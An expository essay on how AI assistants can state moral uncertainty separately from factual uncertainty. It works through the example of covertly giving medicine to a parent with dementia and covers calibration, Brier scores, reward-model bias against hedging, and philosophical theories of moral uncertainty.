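# Stating moral uncertainty separately from factual uncertainty in AI assistants' answers

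## Facts, values and the confidence an answer conveys

An AI assistant's answer conveys both what the assistant recommends and how sure it is. Many everyday questions can raise two kinds of doubt, one about what the facts are and one about what would be right given those facts. An assistant that states moral uncertainty separately from factual uncertainty tells the user how unsure it is about each, instead of covering both with a single cautious phrase.

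Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether it is right to hide her father's medicine in his food, because he has dementia and refuses to take it. Whether the medicine would prevent serious harm is a question of fact, and whether it is permissible to deceive him for his own good is a question of value. If the assistant replies, "It's complicated," the answer is true but nearly useless, because she can't tell which question is in doubt. If the doubt is about the medicine, she should ring the prescriber or a pharmacist, who may be able to settle it quickly. If it is about the deception, which a pharmacist can't settle, she would do better to think about what her father would have wanted when he was well.

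If a user asks whether it is acceptable to give someone a drug secretly, the answer "it's complicated" doesn't show whether the assistant is unsure about the facts or about the values. A more exact answer would not be much longer. An assistant that is unsure about the facts could say, "I don't know whether this drug still does much for him, but if it does, I think you may hide it." One that is unsure about the values could say, "The drug very probably protects him, but I'm not sure that makes it right to trick him."

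Her question is an ordinary one. *Family Caregiver Strategies to Manage Medication Refusals* (Bratches, Stockdill and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 63 people caring for a relative with dementia and found that 79.4% waited and tried again later, 46.0% gave medicines covertly, and about a quarter skipped the dose. The sample is small, but giving medicines covertly is plainly not rare.

The factual doubt matters too. Some people with dementia take antipsychotic drugs for hallucinations or dangerous agitation. *The consequences of antipsychotic medication use for people living with dementia*, a review that pooled earlier studies, found a consistently higher risk of death among those who took them, which has to be weighed against possible relief of severe symptoms. If the father's tablets are antipsychotics, his daughter may be wrong to assume that they protect him, and the deception would then have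 little to justify it. She also needs to know why he refuses them. For *Medication refusal in residential aged care homes*, Garratt, Tolton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 care workers, residents and relatives in Australia. One worker remembered a man who sometimes refused his diuretic, a drug that increases urination, on days when he was going out, because he did not want to spend the outing looking for a toilet.

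*An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* describes lying in dementia care as common but controversial. Telling the truth to a patient who asks about a dead relative can cause great distress. Many professional carers admit they lie to avoid this, even where their codes of practice forbid it. Garratt and colleagues trace the conflict over refused medicine to two duties, protecting older people from harm and respecting their choices. A carer who knows exactly what a medicine does may still be morally uncertain about which duty should give way.

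Official rules mix factual and moral questions. NICE's *A quick guide for care home managers and home care managers*, from the body that writes clinical guidance for England, allows staff to hide medicine only if the person lacks the mental capacity to decide and the medicine is in their best interests. SPS's *Covert administration of medicines*, guidance from a pharmacy service within the National Health Service, adds that the person must be actively refusing, that the benefits must outweigh the risks, and that hiding the medicine must be the option least restrictive of the person's rights and freedom. Whether the person is refusing is a factual question, but weighing benefits against risks requires both an estimate of how large and likely each is and a judgment about how much, say, a longer life matters compared with added drowsiness. SPS also tells staff never to override a refusal by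 someone who has capacity, even if it may harm that person's health, and this rule is a moral position with the force of law.

### What there is to be unsure about

Factual (or empirical) uncertainty is being unsure about a matter of fact, such as whether a treatment works. Normative uncertainty is being unsure what is right, good or ought to be done, in a way that would remain even if one knew all the facts. Moral uncertainty is the part that concerns moral questions; another part is doubt about which theory of rational choice is correct. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows these facts but is still unsure whether she must give the money away, because she does not know how much she owes to distant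 strangers.

One way to tell moral uncertainty from factual uncertainty is to imagine that the facts are known and see whether any doubt remains. Tarsney gives two examples in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. In the first, a man with tickets to a big game vaguely remembers promising to help a friend, Petunia, paint her house that afternoon, and he has no way to reach her. In the second, he knows he agreed by text message, but he was in hospital on a strong painkiller at the time, and he wonders whether a promise made in that state binds him. He must choose between the game and the painting in both cases, but a good enough record of what he said would resolve his doubt only in the first.

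The daughter can apply the same test by supposing she knows for certain that the medicine will prevent a stroke, that her father cannot understand the decision, and that he will never find out. If she is still unsure whether it is acceptable to trick him, her remaining uncertainty is moral.

Interpretive uncertainty is being unsure what a question, word or rule means or covers. When she asks "is it right", she might be asking about the law or about her conscience, and an assistant could be sure of both answers without being sure which one she wants. Rules can be unclear too. Under the SPS guidance, putting medicine in food because someone has trouble swallowing is not covert administration, but applying a medicated patch without the person's knowledge is. Suppose the father agrees on Monday to have his tablet in yoghurt and has forgotten by Tuesday. Whether Tuesday's dose is covert depends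 partly on what "knowledge" means in the rule, which neither medical facts nor ethical theory can settle.

### Confidence in words and in numbers

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. MacAskill and colleagues assign credences to moral theories as well as to factual claims, though it is harder to say what a moral credence is about.

A hedge is a phrase that weakens a claim, such as "I think" or "it is not clear". Verbalized confidence is confidence that a model states in its answer, in words or numbers, as opposed to confidence that researchers compute from its output probabilities. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one group that trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to attach figures such as "61%" to its answers, and another that prompted a model for phrases such as "highly likely". Phrases are awkward to compare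 with one another. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), turning "I am not very sure" into a score usually takes a further step, such as asking people what number they would put on it. The same evaluation cautions that confidence stated in either form may reflect a manner of speaking that the model picked up in training rather than what it knows.

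Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements prove true. Suppose a model answers ten questions such as "Is it safe to crush this tablet?" with 80% confidence in each answer. The model is well calibrated on that set if eight answers are right, and overconfident if only five are.

The Brier score is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. At 80% confidence, a right answer scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a wrong one scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. If eight out of ten answers at that confidence are right, the average score is 0.16. If only five are right, the average is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 the model would get by stating 50% every time.

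Good calibration alone is not very useful. A model that states 50% confidence in every answer and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a user tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards both calibration and making that distinction. If an answer has a true chance *p* of being right and the model states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on *q*, and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so overstating and understating confidence both worsen the expected score.

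Recent evidence suggests that models are rather bad at putting a figure on their own confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared several ways of extracting confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Probabilities taken from inside the model were the best calibrated, followed by measures of how consistently the model repeats an answer, then by confidence expressed in words such as "fairly sure". Stated figures such as "80%" were the worst calibrated, although they look more exact than words.

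### How training shapes the tone

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. After its first training, on a huge mass of text, it simply continues documents. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows an untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It produced George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a note on the Gregorian calendar. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers first train it on examples until it can follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of two replies is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The reward model scores the assistant's replies, and developers adjust the assistant towards those that score well. This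 is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and Lambert describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style. Developers now also train models on tasks with verifiable answers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes newer systems that generate intermediate steps before a final answer. The daughter's question has no verifiable answer, so the tone of the reply she gets presumably depends more on the examples and human ratings than on this added training.

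If raters dislike hedges, an assistant trained on their ratings will learn to leave them out. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found signs of this in older models. Before RLHF, GPT-3 and Llama 2 models hedged more often than they stressed their certainty, but after it they stressed their certainty more often. The study also tested a public reward model on openings to answers about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human judgements used to train that reward model, hedges were only slightly more common in the texts that raters rejected (5.02%) than in those they chose (4.47%). The reward model therefore seems to have penalised hedges much more heavily than the raters did.

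Newer reward models also penalise hedged answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the same public model and four recent ones, putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some of the answers. All five preferred a flat wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer. When the correct answer carried the hedge, their accuracy in choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%. Removing the pattern of internal activity that separates hedged from direct answers reduced the penalty. The reward models then favoured direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they had got wrong, so they already contained information about their own likely errors, which the bias had masked.

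The questions given to these reward models had an answer key. Raters may well judge hedging more favorably on moral questions, where it can seem tactful. If so, the same training would make assistants blunt about facts and vague about values.

An answer without a hedge still conveys confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports an experiment in which 25 participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. An assistant that tells the daughter, without qualification, that hiding the tablets is fine conveys high confidence about both the medicine and the deception, whether or not it has grounds for either.

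### What an outcome can settle

A Brier score can be calculated only once the outcome is known. Suppose the daughter gives up on the tablets, and the assistant puts the chance that her father goes into hospital within a year at 30%. After a year, anyone who knows whether he went into hospital can work out the score. The claim that the medicine prevents harm is harder to check, because nobody can observe the same man both with and without it. Trials get round this by comparing groups of patients, and with enough patients, their results can be used to check a forecast about the drug.

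Now suppose the assistant is 70% confident that hiding the medicine is permissible. She has no obvious outcome to wait for that would test this judgment. If she hides it and her father has a calm, healthy year without finding out, that will please someone who thought the benefit justified the trick, but it has no bearing on the view that the trick wronged him whatever came of it. If he finds out and stops eating, a risk that SPS asks care teams to discuss beforehand, that would count against hiding the medicine on almost any moral view. But a factual forecast could have covered that consequence, and it leaves open whether the deception would have been permissible had he never noticed.

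Moral questions may still have right answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* attributes the difficulty to people not knowing, and having no easy way to find out, which moral principles are true. One could score an assistant's verdicts against majority opinion or a panel of ethicists, but a model could match either perfectly and still be wrong, just as it could if it matched majority opinion about a drug. A trial may later expose the majority's mistake about the drug, but people do not agree on what test would expose a mistake about the deception.

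## What it means to be unsure about a moral question

People can assign probabilities to claims whose truth doesn't depend on chance. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of the 1000th decimal digit of π. The digit is fixed, but someone who hasn't worked it out has no reason to favour any of the ten possibilities. Her credence that it is a 7 should therefore be 0.1, and she should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. They think moral credences work the same way. The fundamental truths of ethics, if there are any, don't depend on chance either, and a person who hasn't worked them out can still believe them to a degree. The parallel is limited because a computer can check the digit of π, but there is no agreed method for checking a moral claim.

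### Credence and choiceworthiness

The philosopher Ted Lockhart published a book on the subject, *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, in 2000, and the account that MacAskill and colleagues defend has since become the default. On this account, a person divides her credence among moral theories, such as utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that does most for everyone's wellbeing. She can also have credences in narrower claims, for instance that killing is worse than letting die. Each theory gives each option a degree of choiceworthiness, which means the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The expected choiceworthiness of an act *a* is

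EC(*a*) = Σ *c*(*t*) × *t*(*a*),

where *c*(*t*) is her credence in theory *t*, *t*(*a*) is the choiceworthiness of the act if that theory is true, and the sum runs over every theory in which she has some credence. She should choose the act with the highest total. The rule copies expected utility theory, the standard account of how to decide when the facts are uncertain.

Under this rule, a theory that someone thinks very unlikely can determine what she should do. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms in a burning building. A collapsed person lies in the room on the right. Four people live behind the closed door on the left, with a 50% chance that they are at home. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a form of utilitarianism that favours the left room,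 where it can expect to save two people, and a credence of 0.01 in a deontological theory, a theory of duties, on which abandoning someone in plain danger is a very grave wrong.

| | Utilitarianism (0.99) | Deontology (0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

For the left room, the sum is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99. The robot should therefore go right, although it is 99% confident in a theory that favours going left. The two rooms differ by 9,000 points on the deontological theory and by only one point on the utilitarian theory, so going right has the higher total whenever the robot's credence in the deontological theory is above about 1 in 9,000. The utilitarian scores already include the robot's factual doubt about whether the residents are at home, so someone who saw only the two totals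 could not tell how much of its uncertainty was moral.

Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Szabo and colleagues consider it unacceptable and propose, as one alternative, ranking acts by the credence-weighted median of their scores, which they prove is not fanatical. Under this rule, the robot would go left however terrible the wrong might be on the less likely theory, which seems to give too little weight to how bad that wrong could be. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a worse version of the problem, in which some acts are infinitely wrong according to one theory. A person should arguably have some tiny credence that any given act is infinitely wrong and some that it is infinitely right, which leaves the sum undefined. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a small chance of an infinitely good heaven causes the same trouble for ordinary decisions under factual uncertainty. That is true,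 but they concede that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution there either.

The arithmetic also assumes that a point on one theory is worth the same as a point on another. *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty* (Theisen, 2024) describes this comparison as one of the main challenges for the approach. MacAskill and colleagues argue that such comparisons often make sense, at least roughly. Even so, nobody can make them precisely enough to justify an adviser quoting figures like those in the table.

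### Certainty and importance

The formula is useful to someone giving advice because it separates how sure a person is from how much is at stake. Theisen illustrates this with a gynaecologist whose patient is 12 weeks pregnant and wants an abortion. The doctor is 70% sure that the fetus lacks the moral status that would make the abortion wrong. Theisen scores performing the abortion at −100 if the fetus has that status, and refusing at −40 if it doesn't. The other two outcomes score 0. The expected value of performing the abortion is 0.3 × (−100) = −30, and that of refusing is 0.7 × (−40) = −28. Refusing scores slightly higher, so the doctor should refuse even while thinking that the abortion is probably permissible.

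If wrongly refusing scored −50 instead, the total for refusing would drop to −35 and the doctor should go ahead. The doctor is 70% sure in both versions, so a colleague who heard only that figure could not work out which choice the rule favours. Theisen chose the numbers arbitrarily, and they are not evidence about the ethics of abortion.

A daughter who asks whether she may hide her father's medicine needs to know how confident the assistant is that it's all right, and how serious the wrong would be if it isn't. An assistant might tell her, "It's probably all right, and if I'm wrong, it's a small discourtesy," or "It's probably all right, but if I'm wrong, you would be seriously betraying a man who can't object." Both answers express the same confidence, but she could reasonably act on the first and hesitate over the second. Stakes matter in factual advice as well, but people usually mention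 them there. A pharmacist who gives the odds of a side effect will normally say what the side effect is.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that one rule should cover both moral and factual uncertainty. In their example, Sophie is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but she is unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether she is unsure about what chickens can experience or about what it takes to be a person in the morally relevant sense. They think it would be bizarre if she had to find out which before she could decide. Even if they are right, the two kinds of uncertainty are still worth separating if Sophie has time to look into the question, because research on the minds of chickens would help with the first doubt but not the second.

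### Following a favourite theory

Edward Gracely proposed a simpler rule in 1996, which is to follow the moral theory that seems most likely to be true. This avoids having to compare stakes across theories, but ignoring the stakes can lead to bad choices. Suppose a person is 51% confident in a theory on which one option is fine and the alternative slightly wrong, and 49% confident in a theory on which the first option is gravely wrong and the alternative fine. If she follows the theory she finds more likely, she takes a 49% risk of doing something gravely wrong to avoid a 51% risk of a minor wrong. MacAskill and colleagues call such choices reckless.

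The rule also depends on how one counts theories. In another of their examples, Sophie has 60% credence in utilitarianism, on which she may kill one person to save ten, and 40% in a view that forbids it. Utilitarianism is her favourite theory, so under the rule she should kill. Then she learns utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30%. The view that forbids killing is now her favourite, so under the rule she should not kill, although she has learned nothing that bears on this killing. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman tried to repair the rule by treating two theories as one only when a person is certain she will never face a case in which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this would split a person's credence among many theories. Someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of a rival theory would have to follow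 utilitarianism, even where all 98 versions opposed it. According to Theisen, philosophers have now largely abandoned the rule, including some who used to defend it.

Sophie's case also suggests that an assistant gives a steadier answer when it states its confidence in a verdict than when it names the theory it finds most plausible. Her credence that the killing is wrong is the sum of her credences in every theory that forbids it, so it stays at 40% however finely she divides utilitarianism. The verdict is also usually what the user asked about.

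### What a moral credence is about

Suppose an assistant says, "I am 70% sure that hiding the tablets is wrong." What it is 70% sure of depends on what moral judgments are, and Theisen compares four views.

According to moral realism, there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or does. On this view, the sentence expresses a credence of 0.7 that the deception is wrong. The deception could be wrong even if everyone the daughter knows approved of it. Much of the literature on moral uncertainty assumes realism, although most of the lay people in Theisen's studies did not.

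Cultural relativists hold that the truth of a moral claim depends on the norms of a culture. On this view, the assistant is 70% sure that the accepted values of some culture condemn hiding the tablets, and it ought to say which culture. A good survey could help answer the question. Individual relativists hold that the truth depends on a person's own values. If the daughter says the sentence to herself, she means that the trick probably conflicts with her values, which she can check by reflecting. If the assistant says it about her values, it is guessing, and she can check better than it can.

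Both forms of relativism make factual and moral uncertainty harder to tell apart. If moral truths depend on what people value, then someone who imagines knowing all the facts must also imagine knowing what people value, and that knowledge may resolve her moral uncertainty too. A relativist can keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate only by excluding people's values from the facts that the person imagines knowing.

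*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) uses "credence" to mean the share of a population that endorses a theory. If half the population supports one theory and half supports another, each gets a credence of 0.5, even if no individual has any doubt. This number measures disagreement, so an assistant that used it to express its own uncertainty would mislead the user unless it explained where the number came from.

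The sentence is hardest to interpret under the fourth view, non-cognitivism, which holds that moral judgments express attitudes, such as desire or disapproval, rather than beliefs. A credence is a degree of belief, so it isn't obvious that the 70% measures anything.

### Smith's argument and the replies

Michael Smith turned this difficulty into an argument against non-cognitivism in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2009, first published in 2002). Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, sets out the three ways Smith thinks evaluative judgments vary. Certitude is how confident a person is in the judgment. Importance is how desirable or undesirable she takes the thing to be. Robustness is how stable her confidence is when she gets new information. Someone might be very confident that white lies are slightly wrong and much less confident that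 eating meat is terribly wrong, and a single good book might change her mind about either.

If moral judgments are beliefs, their certitude, importance and robustness are easy to represent. Certitude is how confident a person is in the belief, importance is how wrong she believes something to be, and robustness is how stable the belief is. Smith argues that a desire varies only in strength and stability, so its strength would have to represent either certitude or importance and could not represent both. He concludes that moral judgments cannot be desires or anything like them. Lars Bergström had raised the same problem in a Swedish textbook in 1990.

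A non-cognitivist might try to treat certitude as a kind of stability, so that being sure of a moral opinion means that the opinion is hard to change. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Metaethical Implications*, a chapter of their book, give the counterexample of a person who swings between strong moral opinions depending on which newspaper she reads. She is very sure of each opinion even though she doesn't hold it for long.

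They also consider an account with two layers of desire, on which judging that it is right to keep promises means desiring to desire to keep them. The strength of the lower desire represents importance, and the strength of the upper one represents certitude. But it is unclear why these roles should not be reversed. Credence also has a maximum of 1, while desires have no obvious ceiling, so it is hard to say what 70% would be 70% of. The strength of the upper desire can also differ from certitude. If a demon threatened to harm your family unless you desired to keep all your promises, you would badly want to have that desire, however sure or unsure you were that keeping them is right.

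Lenman and Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, both replied to Smith, and both have defended hybrid views that add a belief to the attitude. On Lenman's version, a daughter who wonders whether hiding the tablets is wrong is wondering whether an improved version of herself, better informed and cleverer, would disapprove of it. "I am 70% sure this is wrong" then expresses a credence of 0.7 that her improved self would disapprove, so the number makes sense again. But as MacAskill and colleagues point out, what an improved self would disapprove of is an empirical fact. The daughter could know what that self would say and still ask whether it was right. Lenman's account leaves out this doubt, which is the one an assistant would be trying to report when it separated moral from factual uncertainty.

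Ridge tries to bring it back by making certitude depend on both the person's confidence about what such an adviser would approve of and the relative strength of her desire to do what the adviser approves of. Someone who says "I am 70% sure" would then be reporting a mixture of a belief and a desire. MacAskill and colleagues consider this addition indefensible. In a later paper, Ridge still accepts Smith's starting point, that a plausible account should distinguish confidence, importance and robustness.

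Andrew Sepielli and Julia Staffel explain moral uncertainty without appealing to beliefs. They build on Mark Schroeder's theory that a moral judgment combines one attitude, such as blame, with a second attitude towards it, which he calls "being for". Having two attitudes lets their account represent both how certain someone is and how important they think the matter is. "I am 70% sure this is wrong" would presumably describe how strongly the speaker is for blaming people who hide medicine.

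Makins (2021), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, thinks these repairs are unnecessary, because ordinary attitudes already have a third dimension. A single scale from "like" to "dislike" puts a person with no feelings about something at the same midpoint as a person with strong feelings both ways. In 1972 the psychologist K.J. Kaplan proposed telling them apart by measuring the positive and negative sides of an attitude separately. Makins calls the second person ambivalent, and says she is more ambivalent when her competing reasons are stronger and more evenly matched. His main example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who could not decide during the war whether to join the Free French or stay with his mother. Makins finds it more natural to call the student torn than to call him uncertain, as one might be about tomorrow's weather. Ambivalence also behaves as low certitude should. It comes in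 degrees and changes over time, and studies of diet, smoking and drug use have found that ambivalent people are less likely to act on their attitudes. Theisen credits Robinson and Steele (2022) with a similar reading.

On this reading, "I am 70% sure this is wrong" means roughly that the speaker feels pulled both ways, but more strongly against the act than towards it. The percentage is figurative, since Makins gives no exact measure of ambivalence. A bigger worry is that people can be torn without being in doubt. Makins counts someone as ambivalent even when one set of reasons decisively outweighs the other. The daughter might be certain that she must hide the tablets and still hate doing it, and it seems wrong to call her reluctance uncertainty. In reply to a related objection, Makins says that non-cognitivists need not recognise uncertainty as well as ambivalence, because they don't think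 moral judgments are beliefs. That is consistent, but ordinary speakers seem to recognise both.

An assistant can say something useful without settling this dispute. "There are strong reasons on both sides, and I think the reasons against are somewhat stronger" would make sense to both a realist and Makins, while "I am 70% sure" commits the speaker to more.

### Whether moral uncertainty changes what one ought to do

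Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson argue that a person ought to do whatever the true moral theory requires, and that her moral uncertainty doesn't change this.

MacAskill and colleagues try to show otherwise with the case of Susan, a doctor with one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a woman named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. If Anne gets the whole dose, she survives with a welfare of 50, and if Charlotte gets it, she recovers fully, with a welfare of 100. If Susan splits the dose, each survives at 49. Susan thinks two moral theories are equally likely, one on which a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's and one on which it doesn't count at all. Giving everything to Anne is worth 50 on either theory, giving everything to Charlotte is worth 100 or 0, and splitting is worth 98 or 49, so the expected values are 50, 50 and 73.5. Splitting the dose is slightly wrong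 on both theories, but anything else looks reckless. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that "ought" has two senses here, one fixed by the true theory and one that takes Susan's uncertainty into account.

Weatherson objects that a good person cares about helping the needy and keeping her promises. Someone who splits the dose to limit her chances of acting wrongly seems to care about rightness for its own sake, which he regards as a kind of fetish. But a person can care about rightness and about these other things too. Weatherson allows that someone might reasonably avoid an act because it risked being cowardly or unfair. If so, a person who doesn't know whether kindness matters more than honesty already faces a real question about how to act on her doubt.

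Another objection is that the doubts never end. Someone unsure about morality may be unsure how to handle that uncertainty, then unsure how to handle the new uncertainty, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues answer that no human can be uncertain at infinitely many levels. They add that any theory of rational choice faces the same challenge, since people can doubt that theory too.

Harman objects that if people ought, in any sense, to act on their own moral beliefs, then someone who is certain of a monstrous view seems blameless when he acts on it, yet Hitler was not blameless. Theisen reports two replies, from Sepielli and Geyer. One is that a person may deserve blame even for doing what he ought to do given his own moral beliefs. The other is that only well-founded moral ignorance could be an excuse. MacAskill and colleagues similarly stress that Susan, unlike Hitler, has done her best to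 find out what is right. Harman holds that believing a wrong act to be required already shows too little concern for what makes it wrong. That is plausible about Hitler but strange to say about Susan, who hesitates because she takes both patients seriously.

Another detail of Susan's case is harder for Harman and Weatherson to explain. Suppose she could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has thought about chimpanzees for years and gives her reasons. It seems obvious that she ought to buy it. But on either moral theory, it would be better to give the drug to the right patient and keep the $5. So if Susan ought to do whatever is in fact right, she ought not to buy the letter.

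If Harman and Weatherson are right, an assistant's moral doubt makes no difference to whether the daughter ought to hide the tablets. She still has reason to want to hear about that doubt, because she is relying on an adviser that may be mistaken. Similarly, a passer-by's doubt doesn't change which road leads to a village, but a traveller would want to hear about it so that she knows to ask someone else. If the assistant is 70% sure that the deception is wrong and calls it wrong without qualification, the daughter may stop thinking about the question too soon. An assistant that accepted the objection would have to leave out only the advice to choose the morally safer option because she is unsure.

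## Whether factual and moral uncertainty can be told apart

An assistant can report its factual and moral doubts separately only if it can tell them apart. By the usual test, a doubt is moral if it would remain once every relevant fact was known. *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism*, an introductory essay, applies this test to doubts about animals. Whether shrimps can feel pain is a question of fact, but someone who knew everything about shrimps could still be unsure whether a minor gain for a person justifies killing an animal.

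### Hard cases for the test

Suppose an angler doesn't know whether a hooked trout feels pain, so he asks whether his hobby is wrong. Biologists have found that trout have nerve cells that respond to injury, and that injured trout behave oddly, but less so when given a painkiller. Some researchers conclude that fish feel pain. Others think that pain requires a neocortex, a part of the brain that fish lack. The angler could learn all this and everything else about the trout's nerves, and still wonder whether the fish suffers.

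His doubt is factual, because it concerns what the fish experiences, and he could have it without caring what he ought to do. It can look moral because it might survive any amount of research. The test gives the right result only if "every fact" includes facts about experience that nobody knows how to discover. An assistant that sorted doubts by whether a scientist could settle them would misclassify this one as moral.

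Words such as "cruel" cause a different problem. Philosophers call them thick terms, a label Bernard Williams made popular in the 1980s, because they describe and evaluate at once. Someone who calls a trick cruel is saying something about the suffering it causes and also condemning it. Suppose the daughter considering hiding her father's medicine asks whether that would be cruel. If the assistant imagines her knowing every fact, it has to decide whether "the trick is cruel" is one of them. Her doubt counts as factual if it is, but may count as moral if it isn't.

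R. M. Hare thought a speaker could always separate description from evaluation. On his view, the assistant can split her question into how much distress the trick would cause and whether causing it would be wrong. John McDowell doubted that this always works. He argued that someone who didn't share the point of view behind a word like "cruel" might be unable to tell which new cases it applies to, because the cases may have nothing in common except what people with that point of view see in them. If McDowell is right, her question may have no purely descriptive half. The assistant can still avoid much of the trouble by using plainer words, such as "he would probably be frightened if he found out, and I'm not sure the benefit justifies that." Some of the doubt may also be about what "cruel" means.

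Some moral doubts derive from factual ones. Theisen gives the example of a truck driver who doesn't know whether there are people in front of the truck. The driver might well say "I don't know whether it's right to drive forward", but looking at the road would end the doubt. Some philosophers call this derived moral uncertainty, as opposed to fundamental moral uncertainty. In this report it counts as purely factual uncertainty, even when it is expressed in moral language.

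The driver's case is much harder to classify if he knows there is a one in 10,000 chance that someone is in the way but can't decide whether that is low enough. Learning whether the road was clear would settle his decision, so his doubt counts as factual under the test. But he already knows the odds, and he is unsure how much risk he may impose on other people, which is a moral question. MacAskill and colleagues allow for this sort of doubt when they mention a person who is unsure how risk-averse she morally ought to be.

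One way to fix the test is to run it in both directions. Suppose the driver learned every moral truth, including the truth about acceptable risk, but nothing new about the road. His doubt would disappear again. Since either kind of knowledge would remove the doubt, calling it just factual or just moral is incomplete. The daughter may have the same kind of doubt about the medicine, and an assistant could express it by saying, "It will probably protect him, but I'm not sure that 'probably' is enough to justify tricking him."

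### The split used in machine learning

Machine learning researchers also distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. A person who has seen an unfamiliar coin tossed twice has epistemic uncertainty about whether it is fair. After 10,000 tosses she has very little uncertainty about its fairness, but she still can't predict the next toss.

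This is a different distinction from the one between facts and values, and it cuts across it.

| | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Too few trials to know how often a drug causes falls | One patient in ten falls, and nobody can predict which |
| Moral | No settled view on whether kindness can justify a trick | Raters split 60 to 40 on the trick, however many take part |

Both entries in the first row are doubts about facts. The daughter could reduce the first by finding a better study, but she would have to respond to the second by deciding whether a one in ten chance of a fall is worth taking.

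A moral realist will say that moral truths aren't random, so all fundamental moral uncertainty is epistemic. But when a model learns ethics from people's ratings, their disagreement appears as noise in its data. Strictly, the model's uncertainty is about how the next rater will answer, which is a fact about that rater. It becomes moral uncertainty only if one treats the ratings as evidence of what is right, or as what makes it right.

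The line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the model and the information it has, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021) point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. If doctors began to record each patient's blood pressure, they might predict some of the falls that had looked random. In any case, hearing that an assistant's uncertainty is mostly epistemic would not help the daughter decide whether to ring the pharmacist or think harder about deception.

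### The hidden medicine in numbers

Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.7 in moral view A and 0.3 in moral view B. View A permits hiding the medicine only if the medicine prevents serious harm, and view B never permits hiding it. The assistant thinks the probability that the medicine prevents serious harm is 0.8. Suppose also that the two questions are independent, so learning about the medicine would not change its credence in either view. Hiding the medicine is permissible only if A is correct and the medicine prevents serious harm, and the probability of both is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

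If the assistant reported only the 56%, it would sound almost evenly split, and the daughter could not tell why. One way to find out how much each question contributes is to measure the uncertainty in bits. For a claim with probability *p*, the uncertainty is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

This is 0 when the claim is certainly true or certainly false, and it reaches its maximum of 1 bit at *p* = 0.5. At 0.56 it is 0.99 bits. The next step is to settle one question at a time and measure the uncertainty that remains.

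| What the assistant learns | Chance of learning it | Credence in "permissible" afterwards | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The medicine prevents serious harm | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| It does not | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| View A is correct | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| View B is correct | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Settling the facts leaves 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.71 bits of uncertainty on average, removing about 0.28 of the original 0.99. Settling the values leaves 0.7 × 0.72 = 0.51 bits on average, removing about 0.48. If the assistant could have only one of the two answers, the moral one would help more on average.

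Swapping the two numbers gives a credence in A of 0.8 and a 0.7 chance that the medicine prevents serious harm. The total is still 0.56, but settling the facts now removes 0.48 bits of uncertainty and settling the values only 0.28. An assistant that gave only the total would say the same thing in both cases, although the daughter has more reason to ring the pharmacist in the second.

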